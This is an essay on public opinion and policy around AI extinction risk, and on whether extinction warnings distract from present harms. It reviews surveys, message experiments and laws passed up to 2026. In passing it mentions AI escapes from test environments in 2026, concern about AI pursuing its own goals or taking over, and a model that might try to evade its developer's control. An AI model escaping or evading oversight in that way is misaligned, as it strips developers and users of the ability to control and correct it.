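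The magazine's headline that these voters "don't care" seems unfair. They could choose only two issues, and a voter behind on rent may reasonably choose the cost of living. The poll also gave no timeframe for "likely", so some may have meant a distant century. Others may have seen no candidate offering to address the danger. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares it with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

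The 6% also includes everyone who chose AI because of jobs, deepfakes or data centres, so no kind of AI harm was a major voting issue in June 2026.

### How extinction compares with other fears

YouGov's spring 2026 survey gives the most detailed comparison. YouGov asked each person about ten possible effects of AI, chosen at random from a list of fifteen, and separately about the end of the human race. Deepfakes worried people most, with 63% very concerned, followed by a decline in human oversight of decisions (57%), political propaganda (56%) and the loss of privacy (54%). Fewer were very concerned about AI replacing human jobs (45%) or about the end of the human race (18%).

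AI reinforcing society's biases came last of the fifteen harms on the list, with 37% very concerned, though the public still ranks it well above extinction. Critics of extinction warnings have talked about bias more than almost any other harm, at least since Crawford and Calo's 2016 article. The critics are right that most people worry more about AI's everyday harms than about extinction, but the harms people worry about most are not always the ones the critics emphasise.

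YouGov found a similar gap in March 2026 when it asked about technology in general. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 79% about its effect on children's development.

People also fear for society more than for themselves. In the spring survey, 46% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, while 28% expected a negative effect on their own lives. About three-quarters were at least somewhat concerned about AI replacing human jobs. Among people with jobs, 36% were concerned about losing their job, or some of their hours or pay, to AI. Of all respondents, 2% said this had already happened to them. Fear for jobs is therefore largely fear about what will happen to other people, so it resembles fear for humanity more than the usual contrast between the two suggests.

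### Three experiments with headlines

Polls can show that people hold both fears, but not whether one weakens the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* by showing some people frightening headlines and comparing their answers with those of people who hadn't seen them.

The researchers ran three experiments in 2024. The first, on 1 February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. Nobody could take part twice.

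Each experiment divided participants into four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second saw five about AI's immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and the control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in style.

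Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways:

- capability, meaning how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it
- likelihood, meaning how likely the outcome is within the next ten years
- impact, meaning how significant the outcome would be if it happened

The capability question mixes what a system could do with what it is likely to do. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi worried that people's answers might also combine how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second.

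Hoes and Gilardi also preregistered the studies, which means they published their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. This makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards and pretend to have predicted it. But they registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, some results will look real by luck. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. If none of the 69 effects existed, three or four tests would still be expected to give values below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi therefore also report p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

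The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on the average rating, with the adjusted p-value in brackets.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
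| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines clearly made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but only by about 6 or 7% of the rating scale's range. On a ten-point version of the same question in Study 3, the increase was 0.31 points, with an adjusted p-value of 0.25, so even this result depends somewhat on the scale.

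If extinction headlines distracted people from AI's immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In Study 1 they rose, perhaps because a frightening story about AI makes people more willing to believe other bad things about it. In Study 3 none of the ratings of immediate harm changed reliably. With or without the headlines, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising given that one of them is the end of humanity.

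The contrary evidence comes from Study 2, in which participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale after reading about extinction, as the distraction argument predicts. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, but the result should still count as evidence, since 0.049 would have. People might well think a biased hiring program less serious after reading about human extinction.

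Study 3 repeated the test with more people and found a small change in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. That makes it more likely that the Study 2 result was also chance, but doesn't rule out a real effect. Study 3 had no British participants, so it could not have reproduced an effect that occurred mainly in Britain. Its participants also rated all the statements, whereas those in Study 2 rated only one for each type of outcome. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is a more careful claim than their title.

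### What the experiments leave open

Participants saw the headlines once and answered straight away. A newspaper reader in September 2026 might have seen extinction stories every day for weeks, and agenda-setting works through that kind of repetition. A single exposure can't show whether repetition would make people more frightened, tired of the subject or less interested in other AI news.

Ratings are also a weak test of distraction, because they don't make people choose between concerns. A person can give ten out of ten to extinction, deepfakes and unemployment, then read only about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank outcomes, but their article bases its test of distraction on the ratings. A survey of readers also can't measure how extinction warnings affect the priorities of governments and funders.

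The participants may not have been typical readers either, because people who join an online research panel probably know more about technology than average. Balancing the sample by gender and ideology doesn't correct for that. ChatGPT rewrote the headlines in the sober style of the *New York Times*, which made them easier to compare but may have removed some of what makes real ones frightening. The rewritten headlines were much more restrained than an AI researcher's post saying that the people building AI think it could kill everyone.

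The data also predate the escapes from test environments and the resignations and warnings of 2026. Most participants in 2024 had probably heard of extinction by AI as an idea. By late 2026 they could connect it to named employees and a real hack. Similar headlines might therefore affect people more, or they might have less effect because many people would already have made up their minds.

Quinnipiac's polls allow a rough check on what happened outside the laboratory. In September 2026, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 March. That share might have fallen if the September warnings had made everyday harms seem trivial. But the question covers all of daily life, so concern about one harm could have fallen while concern about another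 rose.

### Which messages make people want to act

Campaigners care more about what people will do than about what they believe. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team had written three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

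Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly selected messages, and the person chose the most and least compelling. This made people choose between messages, whereas ratings would have let them put every message at the top. Each message's score was based on how often people chose it as most or least compelling.

Messages about jobs ranked first on average, and messages about children also did very well. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth of the six themes.

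Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate how quickly something that keeps doubling will grow, and they struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their lives. All three are plausible, but they come from other research, and the message test did not check any of them. The survey evidence on jobs makes the third less convincing, since most people who worry about jobs in general don't seem to worry much about their own. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared about work but rarely connected it with politics, and they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

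The test has clearer limits. It compares messages only with each other, so a message that comes last out of six can still persuade people. Nobody who saw a message about extinction then had the chance to sign a real petition. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could strongly affect a theme's score. A message about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real did so badly that it pulled down the mental-health theme, which would otherwise have scored about average.

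Weapons of mass destruction drew a better response than existential risk, although such weapons are one way AI might help to kill everyone. People may respond better to warnings of extinction when they can picture how it would happen. That would also fit Forlini's guess that the Hugging Face hack helped Coxon's warning to spread.

Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for rules on AI. He and his co-authors accept that AI could cause human extinction, but they recommend talking about jobs and children because they expect this to build support for rules that would also reduce the largest risks.

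The 2026 polls fit the test in some ways. Fear for jobs was high and rising before September. Gallup (2026) found growing concern about Americans losing their jobs to AI, and in August *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported the same worry among young people. In May, CBS News (2026) found that most Americans, young and old, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The Argument found that few people who expect extinction treat AI as a top issue, which also fits the idea that the prospect of extinction doesn't move people to act.

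Other results fit less well. In late September, about as many Americans wanted the government to keep AI under human control as wanted it to protect workers. Keeping AI under human control is close to what most extinction warnings are about, though it is not the same as preventing extinction. Chapman's respondents feared AI's effect on politics more than its effect on work, and YouGov's respondents worried most about deepfakes. Jobs beat the five alternatives that Trippenbach and colleagues tested, but none of those covered elections, propaganda or fake videos, and a message about rigged elections might have done better.

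The message test also took place almost a year before Coxon's thread, and The Argument's poll three months before. Existential risk might do better in a repeat of either, or people might now be more worried about it but still care more about jobs when they have to choose.

### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares measured what happened when people listened to the argument for an hour, rather than reading five headlines for a minute or two. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the idea that systems trained on human writing might understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

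In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked attendees before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They asked attendees to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times.

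Their average answer rose by about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer before and after. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 went up and six went down. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the change sound bigger than it was.

People who knew little about the subject changed their answers most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it gave a higher answer afterwards, and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher answer and two gave a lower one. Experts may have recognised weaknesses in the argument that newcomers missed, or may have had firmer views, but ten people are too few to tell.

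The audience was far from typical. People chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate beforehand was 50%. When researchers asked AI specialists almost the same question in 2023, but without telling them to assume unimpeded companies, the median was 5%. Before the event, 93% of attendees agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same words in a 2024 survey, so the Harvard location doesn't explain the attendees' higher rate of agreement.

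The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk, so some of the increase could come from social pressure or from answering the same question twice. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because the talk did not convince them. Soares gave the talk and was one of the study's two authors. Even so, an hour of argument quite likely raised some newcomers' estimates, at least for that evening. The survey had no questions about AI's other harms, such as deepfakes or wrongful arrests, so it is unknown whether the talk changed how much people cared about them.

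## Does the extinction debate draw attention from present harms, and whom does it serve?

The distraction argument is mainly about what governments, funders and companies do, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested only individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention as open questions.

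The record up to December 2026 offers partial answers to these questions. American states have passed far more laws about deepfakes and chatbots than about catastrophic risk. Protections against algorithmic discrimination have weakened a lot, but talk of extinction is a poor explanation for that. It is much less clear whether the warnings have made AI companies richer.

### The argument, claim by claim

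Swoboda and colleagues pieced the distraction argument together from editorials, interviews and blog posts, because critics had seldom set it out in academic work. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it
- it lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves
- it lets AI companies steer the discussion towards future risks
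- it leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI

The argument is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues judge these claims "largely unsupported". One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. That is a good reason to check their reasoning closely, which is easy to do because they set it out step by step.

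They accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but find no evidence that warnings caused the growth. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have produced both the boom and the warnings. They add that some of the extra money could pay for work on present harms. This seems right, but they don't cite any study of how investors react to warnings, so the claim that warnings increased investment remains untested.

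Swoboda and colleagues also accept that executives are prominent in AI policy. But academics, politicians and campaigners signed the 2023 statement on extinction too, and executives have long influenced policy in many industries, including tobacco and energy, where companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues grant that executives who lobby for self-regulation may well distract from present harms, but reply that companies lobby this way whether or not anyone is talking about extinction. A critic could answer that the warnings still give AI executives an extra reason to be included in policy discussions, as the people who understand the danger.

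Their case is weakest on whether companies steer the discussion towards the future. They offer two examples from 2024. In February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Later that year, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. These examples are weak evidence, because a company can apologise for a faulty product or silence its staff and still talk about superintelligence. They argue more convincingly that companies have a reason not to frighten people about future AI, since frightened people are more likely to demand rules for the AI those companies sell now.

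The main examples given for politicians are California and President Biden's executive order. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Biden's order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. The claim about politicians needs newer evidence, because Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, later that year.

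The last step, from the four effects to distraction, assumes that people have a fixed amount of attention, so attending to one danger leaves less for the other. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, because people who think about a very large risk may start to notice the smaller ones that lead to it. But they accept some trade-offs. Someone worried about discrimination might prioritize removing prejudice and abuse from training data, while someone worried about an AI takeover might find that nearly useless.

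The argument could also be wrong in general but right about a particular event. The Bletchley summit of November 2023 is the best candidate, because three of its four roundtables on risk concerned existential risk and related dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' view that influential agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, just as climate summits give more time to warming than to lost habitats.

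The summit's organisers defended its focus by saying that other bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation, but that defence depended on how well those bodies did so. The US government has since dropped "AI fairness" from its instructions to scientists, and the European Union has postponed its main rules on high-risk systems. Nothing suggests that the summit caused either decision, but a person harmed by a biased system might fairly say that everyone had left the problem to somebody else.

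### What happened to interest and money in 2023

Häggström explains why extinction warnings could either reduce or increase attention to AI ethics. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories a month on AI's dangers, five on extinction and five on present harms. If the total is fixed and extinction stories rise to eight, stories on present harms fall to two. But the warnings might also persuade the editor that AI matters, and the total might rise to twenty. If twelve of those are about extinction, the other eight are about present harms, which is a smaller share than before but three more stories.

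In 2024 Häggström knew of only two preliminary studies on whether the extinction debate draws attention from present harms. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to tackling problems from AI ethics. Grunewald examined what happened to critics, causes and organisations concerned with present harms after the warnings of spring 2023. He considered each strand of his evidence weak on its own. He worked in AI governance and placed himself closer to people who worry about existential risk.

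Well-known critics gained followers on X faster during and after the warnings. Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan, who all publicly doubted the extinction story, saw sudden jumps. Followers are a crude measure of attention, but we would expect slower growth if the warnings had drawn attention away from these critics. One possible reason for the gains is that journalists who report a warning often look for someone to disagree with it.

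Grunewald also used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. A major product launch makes people search for everything connected with AI, which would distort a simple comparison. He therefore assumed that general interest in AI raises interest in existential risk and in each of the other topics, and removed that shared influence. He treated any remaining connection as the effect of interest in existential risk on interest in the other topic.

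The table shows some of his estimates, in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for a topic usually vary. The second column gives the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in interest in existential risk. The last column gives the actual change from the months before the spring warnings to the months after.

| Search topic | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Actual change |
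|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to +0.30 | −0.5 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |

Most of Grunewald's estimates, including several not shown here, were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. He named copyright as the one possible case of distraction. The interval for "AI ethics" is also entirely below zero, which makes it another possible case, though the estimated effect is small and searches for both topics rose overall.

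The estimates depend on the assumption that only general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in the other topic. That can't be quite right, because a new lawsuit against an AI company might send people to look up copyright in a week when they would otherwise have read about extinction. Grunewald said that the model was not accurate. In the model, interest in existential risk also slightly reduced interest in Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, which suggests that effects of about 0.1 are mostly noise.

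Funding is a harder test of whether the extinction debate draws support from work on present harms, because money a foundation gives to one cause can't go to another. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for Timnit Gebru's research institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work centred on AI's present harms.

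These grants make a sudden loss of support unlikely. A slower loss is still possible, because foundations often take months to decide and may have planned these grants before the spring. The grants also don't show what the critics would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Newer figures point in the same direction but are even harder to compare. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a $500 million programme over five years to give people outside the technology industry more influence over AI. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, guesses that people who warn of extinction have received close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. The foundations' figure is a pledge of future spending, while Marcus is an opponent making a rough guess about past funding. A proper test would track the same funders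 over several years to see whether they cut one kind of grant when they increased the other.

### Which laws have passed

American states have written most of the country's AI laws, and few of those laws concern catastrophic risk. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), from the legislation-tracking company MultiState, counts 136 AI laws that states had enacted by 21 November 2025. Of these, 65 dealt with deepfakes and only one, California's SB 53, dealt with the safety of the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act, on the same subject, was still waiting for the governor's signature.

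Legislators' proposals had a similar balance. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) sorted the year's state bills by topic and placed 2.9% under frontier or foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that most extinction warnings are about. A further 5.4% came under "AI safety". Employment accounted for 9.6%, and automated or high-risk decisions, such as those about loans and housing, for 11.7%.

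In 2026 US states passed a number of laws on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new AI laws by 1 July, 14 of them on companion chatbots or similar products. Two states had passed such laws in 2025. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) uses a narrower definition and finds twelve states with companion-chatbot laws by September, with nine of the laws taking effect in 2027. On either count, these laws outnumber those on the most advanced AI models. Only California, New York and Illinois had enacted broad laws on such models by October, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

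Counting laws can make present harms look better covered than they are. In MultiState's count, 110 of the 136 laws put no duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Most of the deepfake laws forbid people to make or share certain images, so they punish a schoolboy who uses a deepfake app but may not apply to the app's owner. Some do cover companies, such as a Texas law that requires websites and apps to remove a sexual deepfake within 72 hours of a reasonable request. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers wanted the builders of AI held accountable for it, and this law about catastrophic risk does more toward that than most laws about deepfakes.

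### Why protection against discrimination collapsed

At first sight, discrimination is the present harm that best fits the distraction argument. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law against algorithmic discrimination. In 2025 several states considered similar bills, but none enacted one. Virginia's bill got furthest, but the governor vetoed it. Colorado delayed its law until June 2026, then cut it back before it took effect. Babwah Brennen calls the 2025 outcome a "near total collapse" of broad protection.

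The collapse began in 2025, when governments were dropping the language of both safety and fairness. It was nearly complete by July 2026, two months before Jacob Coxon's thread. Only a handful of states introduced laws on catastrophic risk in 2026, whereas such laws should have spread if extinction talk had pushed discrimination aside and taken its place.

Federal pressure partly explains which AI laws states pursued. In December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", and told officials to consider withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order exempted laws on child safety and data-centre infrastructure. State legislators were then very active in both areas, passing 28 data-centre laws in the first half of 2026. Babwah Brennen thinks legislators would have been interested in these areas anyway, but that the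 exemptions may have made it safer to act.

The order can't explain earlier events such as the Virginia veto and Colorado's first delay. The same pressure also fell on state laws about advanced models, which the administration has consistently opposed. A state official who wanted to avoid a fight with Washington had a reason to pass a law about children and chatbots rather than one about discrimination or catastrophic risk.

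Individual cases probably helped as well. In September 2025, parents told a Senate subcommittee about their teenagers' suicides, and most companion-chatbot laws now require companies to plan for users who talk about harming themselves. Job applicants who don't know that software rejected them can't testify about it, which may hurt victims of discrimination more than having to compete with extinction stories for attention.

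California's lawmaking in September 2026, when the extinction story was at its loudest, is a small test of whether that story draws attention from present harms. On 10 September, two days after Coxon's thread, Newsom signed a package of 13 laws to protect children online (Gonzales, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*), which includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). At the end of the month, he signed further laws to protect workers from AI (ABC News, 2026, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*).

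This shows that the warnings did not stop him, but little else. Legislators had done most of the work before the thread appeared. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists two bills on chatbots and child safety that had each passed one chamber by the end of May. Any distraction would show up in the bills legislators start writing in 2027.

Recent changes to the European Union's AI Act show why it helps to ask what caused each law. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The package of amendments that introduced the ban, called the Digital Omnibus, also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI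 Enters Into Force*, 2026).

One package therefore strengthened protection against one present harm and delayed protection against others, and neither decision depended on the extinction debate. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a drive to simplify rules for business, and argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Its proposal did not include the nudification ban. Two months later, the Grok scandal gave legislators an easily understood example of nudification that almost nobody would defend.

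### What federal documents cover

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) looked more broadly at federal attention to AI risks in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They counted how many of 684 federal documents mention each risk and how many describe detailed measures against it. The documents come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's collection of rated laws and policies. They date from January 2020 to January 2026 and include proposed bills as well as laws, orders and agency guidance. One document can mention several risks.

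| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weak security of AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
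| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

AI that pursues its own goals, the focus of most extinction warnings, appears in fewer than half as many documents as discrimination and is mentioned about as often as environmental harm. By this measure, it does not dominate the federal agenda.

A critic could cite different rows. Dangerous capabilities, and weapons and mass harm, both bear on existential risk, and each appears in more documents than discrimination does. But they also cover ordinary hacking and national security, which concerned US policymakers long before anyone signed a statement about extinction. The appendix seems to swap the descriptions of the fraud and weapons categories, so it isn't certain which count belongs to which category.

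Concentration of power, at the bottom of the table, matters both to critics of the technology companies and to people who fear permanent disempowerment, yet only one of the 684 documents describes detailed measures against it. Hung and colleagues suggest that legislators are avoiding such problems because they are hard to agree on and involve many different interests. They also warn that the collection mostly leaves out general laws, which may already cover some of the gaps. For instance, laws against discrimination at work can apply to an employer who uses software.

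### Who profits from the fear?

The charge that extinction talk serves AI companies is partly about their motives. Tenbarge calls apocalyptic announcements a proven way for the AI industry to build market hype and influence regulation, while other people suffer from its pollution, nudification apps and disinformation. Some of her readers could not see why a company would want people to think its product might kill them. One possible reason is that a product sounds like a better investment if people think it is powerful enough to end the world.

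Coxon anticipated this charge, writing that the belief was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press than they use in private. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, said that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. He has an interest in the company's success, so his word isn't proof. But he also admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which a company would be unlikely to say to promote itself.

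Other people warn of extinction without having an AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he began to speak freely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to forbid what the leading companies are trying to build. They sell books and ask for donations, so fear brings them readers and money, but it is hard to see them as promoting an industry that their campaign would ruin if it succeeded.

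Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, makes a subtler charge, which could be true even if nobody is lying. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its engineers as geniuses whose work outsiders can't understand, and that it now seems to believe this itself. Journalists then treat the people who build AI as the obvious authorities on how it will affect the world. This is a good criticism of the coverage in September 2026, much of which relied on AI company staff. It is less convincing as an explanation of where the fear came from, because Ball himself mentions the philosopher Bostrom's 2014 book and the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man needed an AI company to give him the idea.

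Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised AI hype for years, accepts that many of the people warning of extinction are sincere. But he thinks a decade of such warnings has made the leading AI companies wealthier and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time they hear that AI could kill everyone. He considers the resulting concentration of power highly dangerous in itself.

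The history of the companies gives him some support. Fear of dangerous AI was one reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, and former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety started Anthropic in 2021. People who were afraid of the technology thus helped create two of the companies now racing to build it. This is a drawback of the warnings, and a larger one than most people who make the distraction argument claim.

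But this doesn't show that each new warning attracts money. Investors also fund AI because customers buy it, and Marcus doesn't compare investment with and without the warnings. The warnings also have drawbacks for companies. The three state laws on advanced models apply to the same companies whose executives and employees issued the warnings. These laws don't prove that the warnings hurt a large company, which may prefer disclosure rules to stricter ones, but they are hard to explain if fear only ever helps the industry.

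None of this settles whether the danger is real. Companies can profit from fear of a real danger, as smoke alarm makers do, and engineers who are sincerely frightened can be wrong. Marcus thinks Coxon can testify to what his colleagues believe, but that such people have little expertise in how the world works outside their technical field, including how wars are fought. If he's right, their fear is poor evidence about extinction, even though it is informative about AI companies.

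Companies also dismiss existential risk when that suits them. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned that futuristic predictions could crowd out more immediate problems. Swoboda and colleagues list him among the sceptics alongside Gebru, one of the industry's fiercest opponents. Meta was giving away large AI models at the time, so rules aimed at the most powerful models could have cost it a great deal. Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere sells AI to businesses, called it "absurd" to devote all of the public's attention to whether a superintelligence would wipe out humanity.

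Clegg and Gomez may have been sincere, and they may have been right. But anyone who rejects Hubinger's warning because he works for Anthropic should also be suspicious of reassurance from Meta and Cohere. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing the 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, saying it could burden California's AI companies and slow innovation. In that case, the industry's interests were an argument against taking extreme risks more seriously.

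### Why the quarrel is so bitter

Häggström expected researchers in AI safety and AI ethics to accuse each other equally of distraction, but he found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from ethics. This is his impression from reading the literature informally, and he says his own sympathies are with safety. Some people who worry about extinction make the reverse complaint, that the word "safety" became toxic in Washington because politicians associated it with disputes over bias.

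One explanation from the safety side is that the quarrel is partly about status. Hardly anyone says that complaints about police incompetence distract from police corruption, because the same people usually campaign on both, whereas mostly different people campaign on AI extinction risk and AI bias. If a government acts on Yudkowsky's warnings, he will seem right and Gebru, who dismissed them, will seem wrong. Journalists and officials may then listen to him more, and to her less, on every other question about AI. Campaigners on present harms could lose influence this way even if attention were unlimited.

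This probably explains some of the bitterness, but people who think extinction by AI is a fantasy can resent the subject without being concerned about status. To them, an hour that a minister spends on it is wasted. Häggström finds AI ethicists' counterarguments to existential risk weak or missing, so he looks for psychological reasons why they reject it. He moves too quickly, because people often don't bother to write careful replies to ideas they find absurd.

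Grunewald came to think that the argument over whether extinction risk distracts from present harms was itself a distraction. He reasoned that most of the dispute would disappear if both sides agreed on how likely extinction was, because the risk deserves a lot of attention if there is a serious chance that everyone will die and none if the danger doesn't exist. This is mostly right, though people who agreed on the risk could still disagree about where the next dollar would do the most good.

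At least one prominent critic has changed his mind about whether the extinction debate distracts from present harms. Narayanan said in 2025 that he had been wrong about this, though he still thinks extinction forecasts are too unreliable to guide policy. He had considered the effects on individual opinion and on the coalitions that shape policy separately, and thought that events had borne out neither worry. In his view, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, though they remained mostly unwilling to work together. His judgement carries some weight because he gave up an argument that had been useful to his own side.

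### Working on the same problems

Researchers have proposed ways to make that cooperation deliberate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend "critical bridging", which starts from research problems the two fields already share, without requiring either to adopt the other's outlook. Roytburg and Miller want to combine the technical guarantees safety researchers seek with the moral commitments of ethics. For a system that screens job applicants, an ethics researcher could say what fair treatment requires, and a safety researcher could test whether the system still treats applicants fairly when it has a chance to cheat.

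Legislators have begun to use the same tools for both kinds of danger. The Illinois law on advanced models requires companies to arrange yearly outside audits. The California bills that Steptoe lists would require yearly risk assessments of companion chatbots and independent audits of their safety for children. It isn't clear whether either idea came from the other, but a state that trains auditors and gives them the right to inspect AI companies could use them to check for both kinds of danger.

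The tests would still differ, because an auditor who checks how a chatbot responds to a child who mentions suicide may learn nothing about whether the model behind it would try to evade its developer's control.
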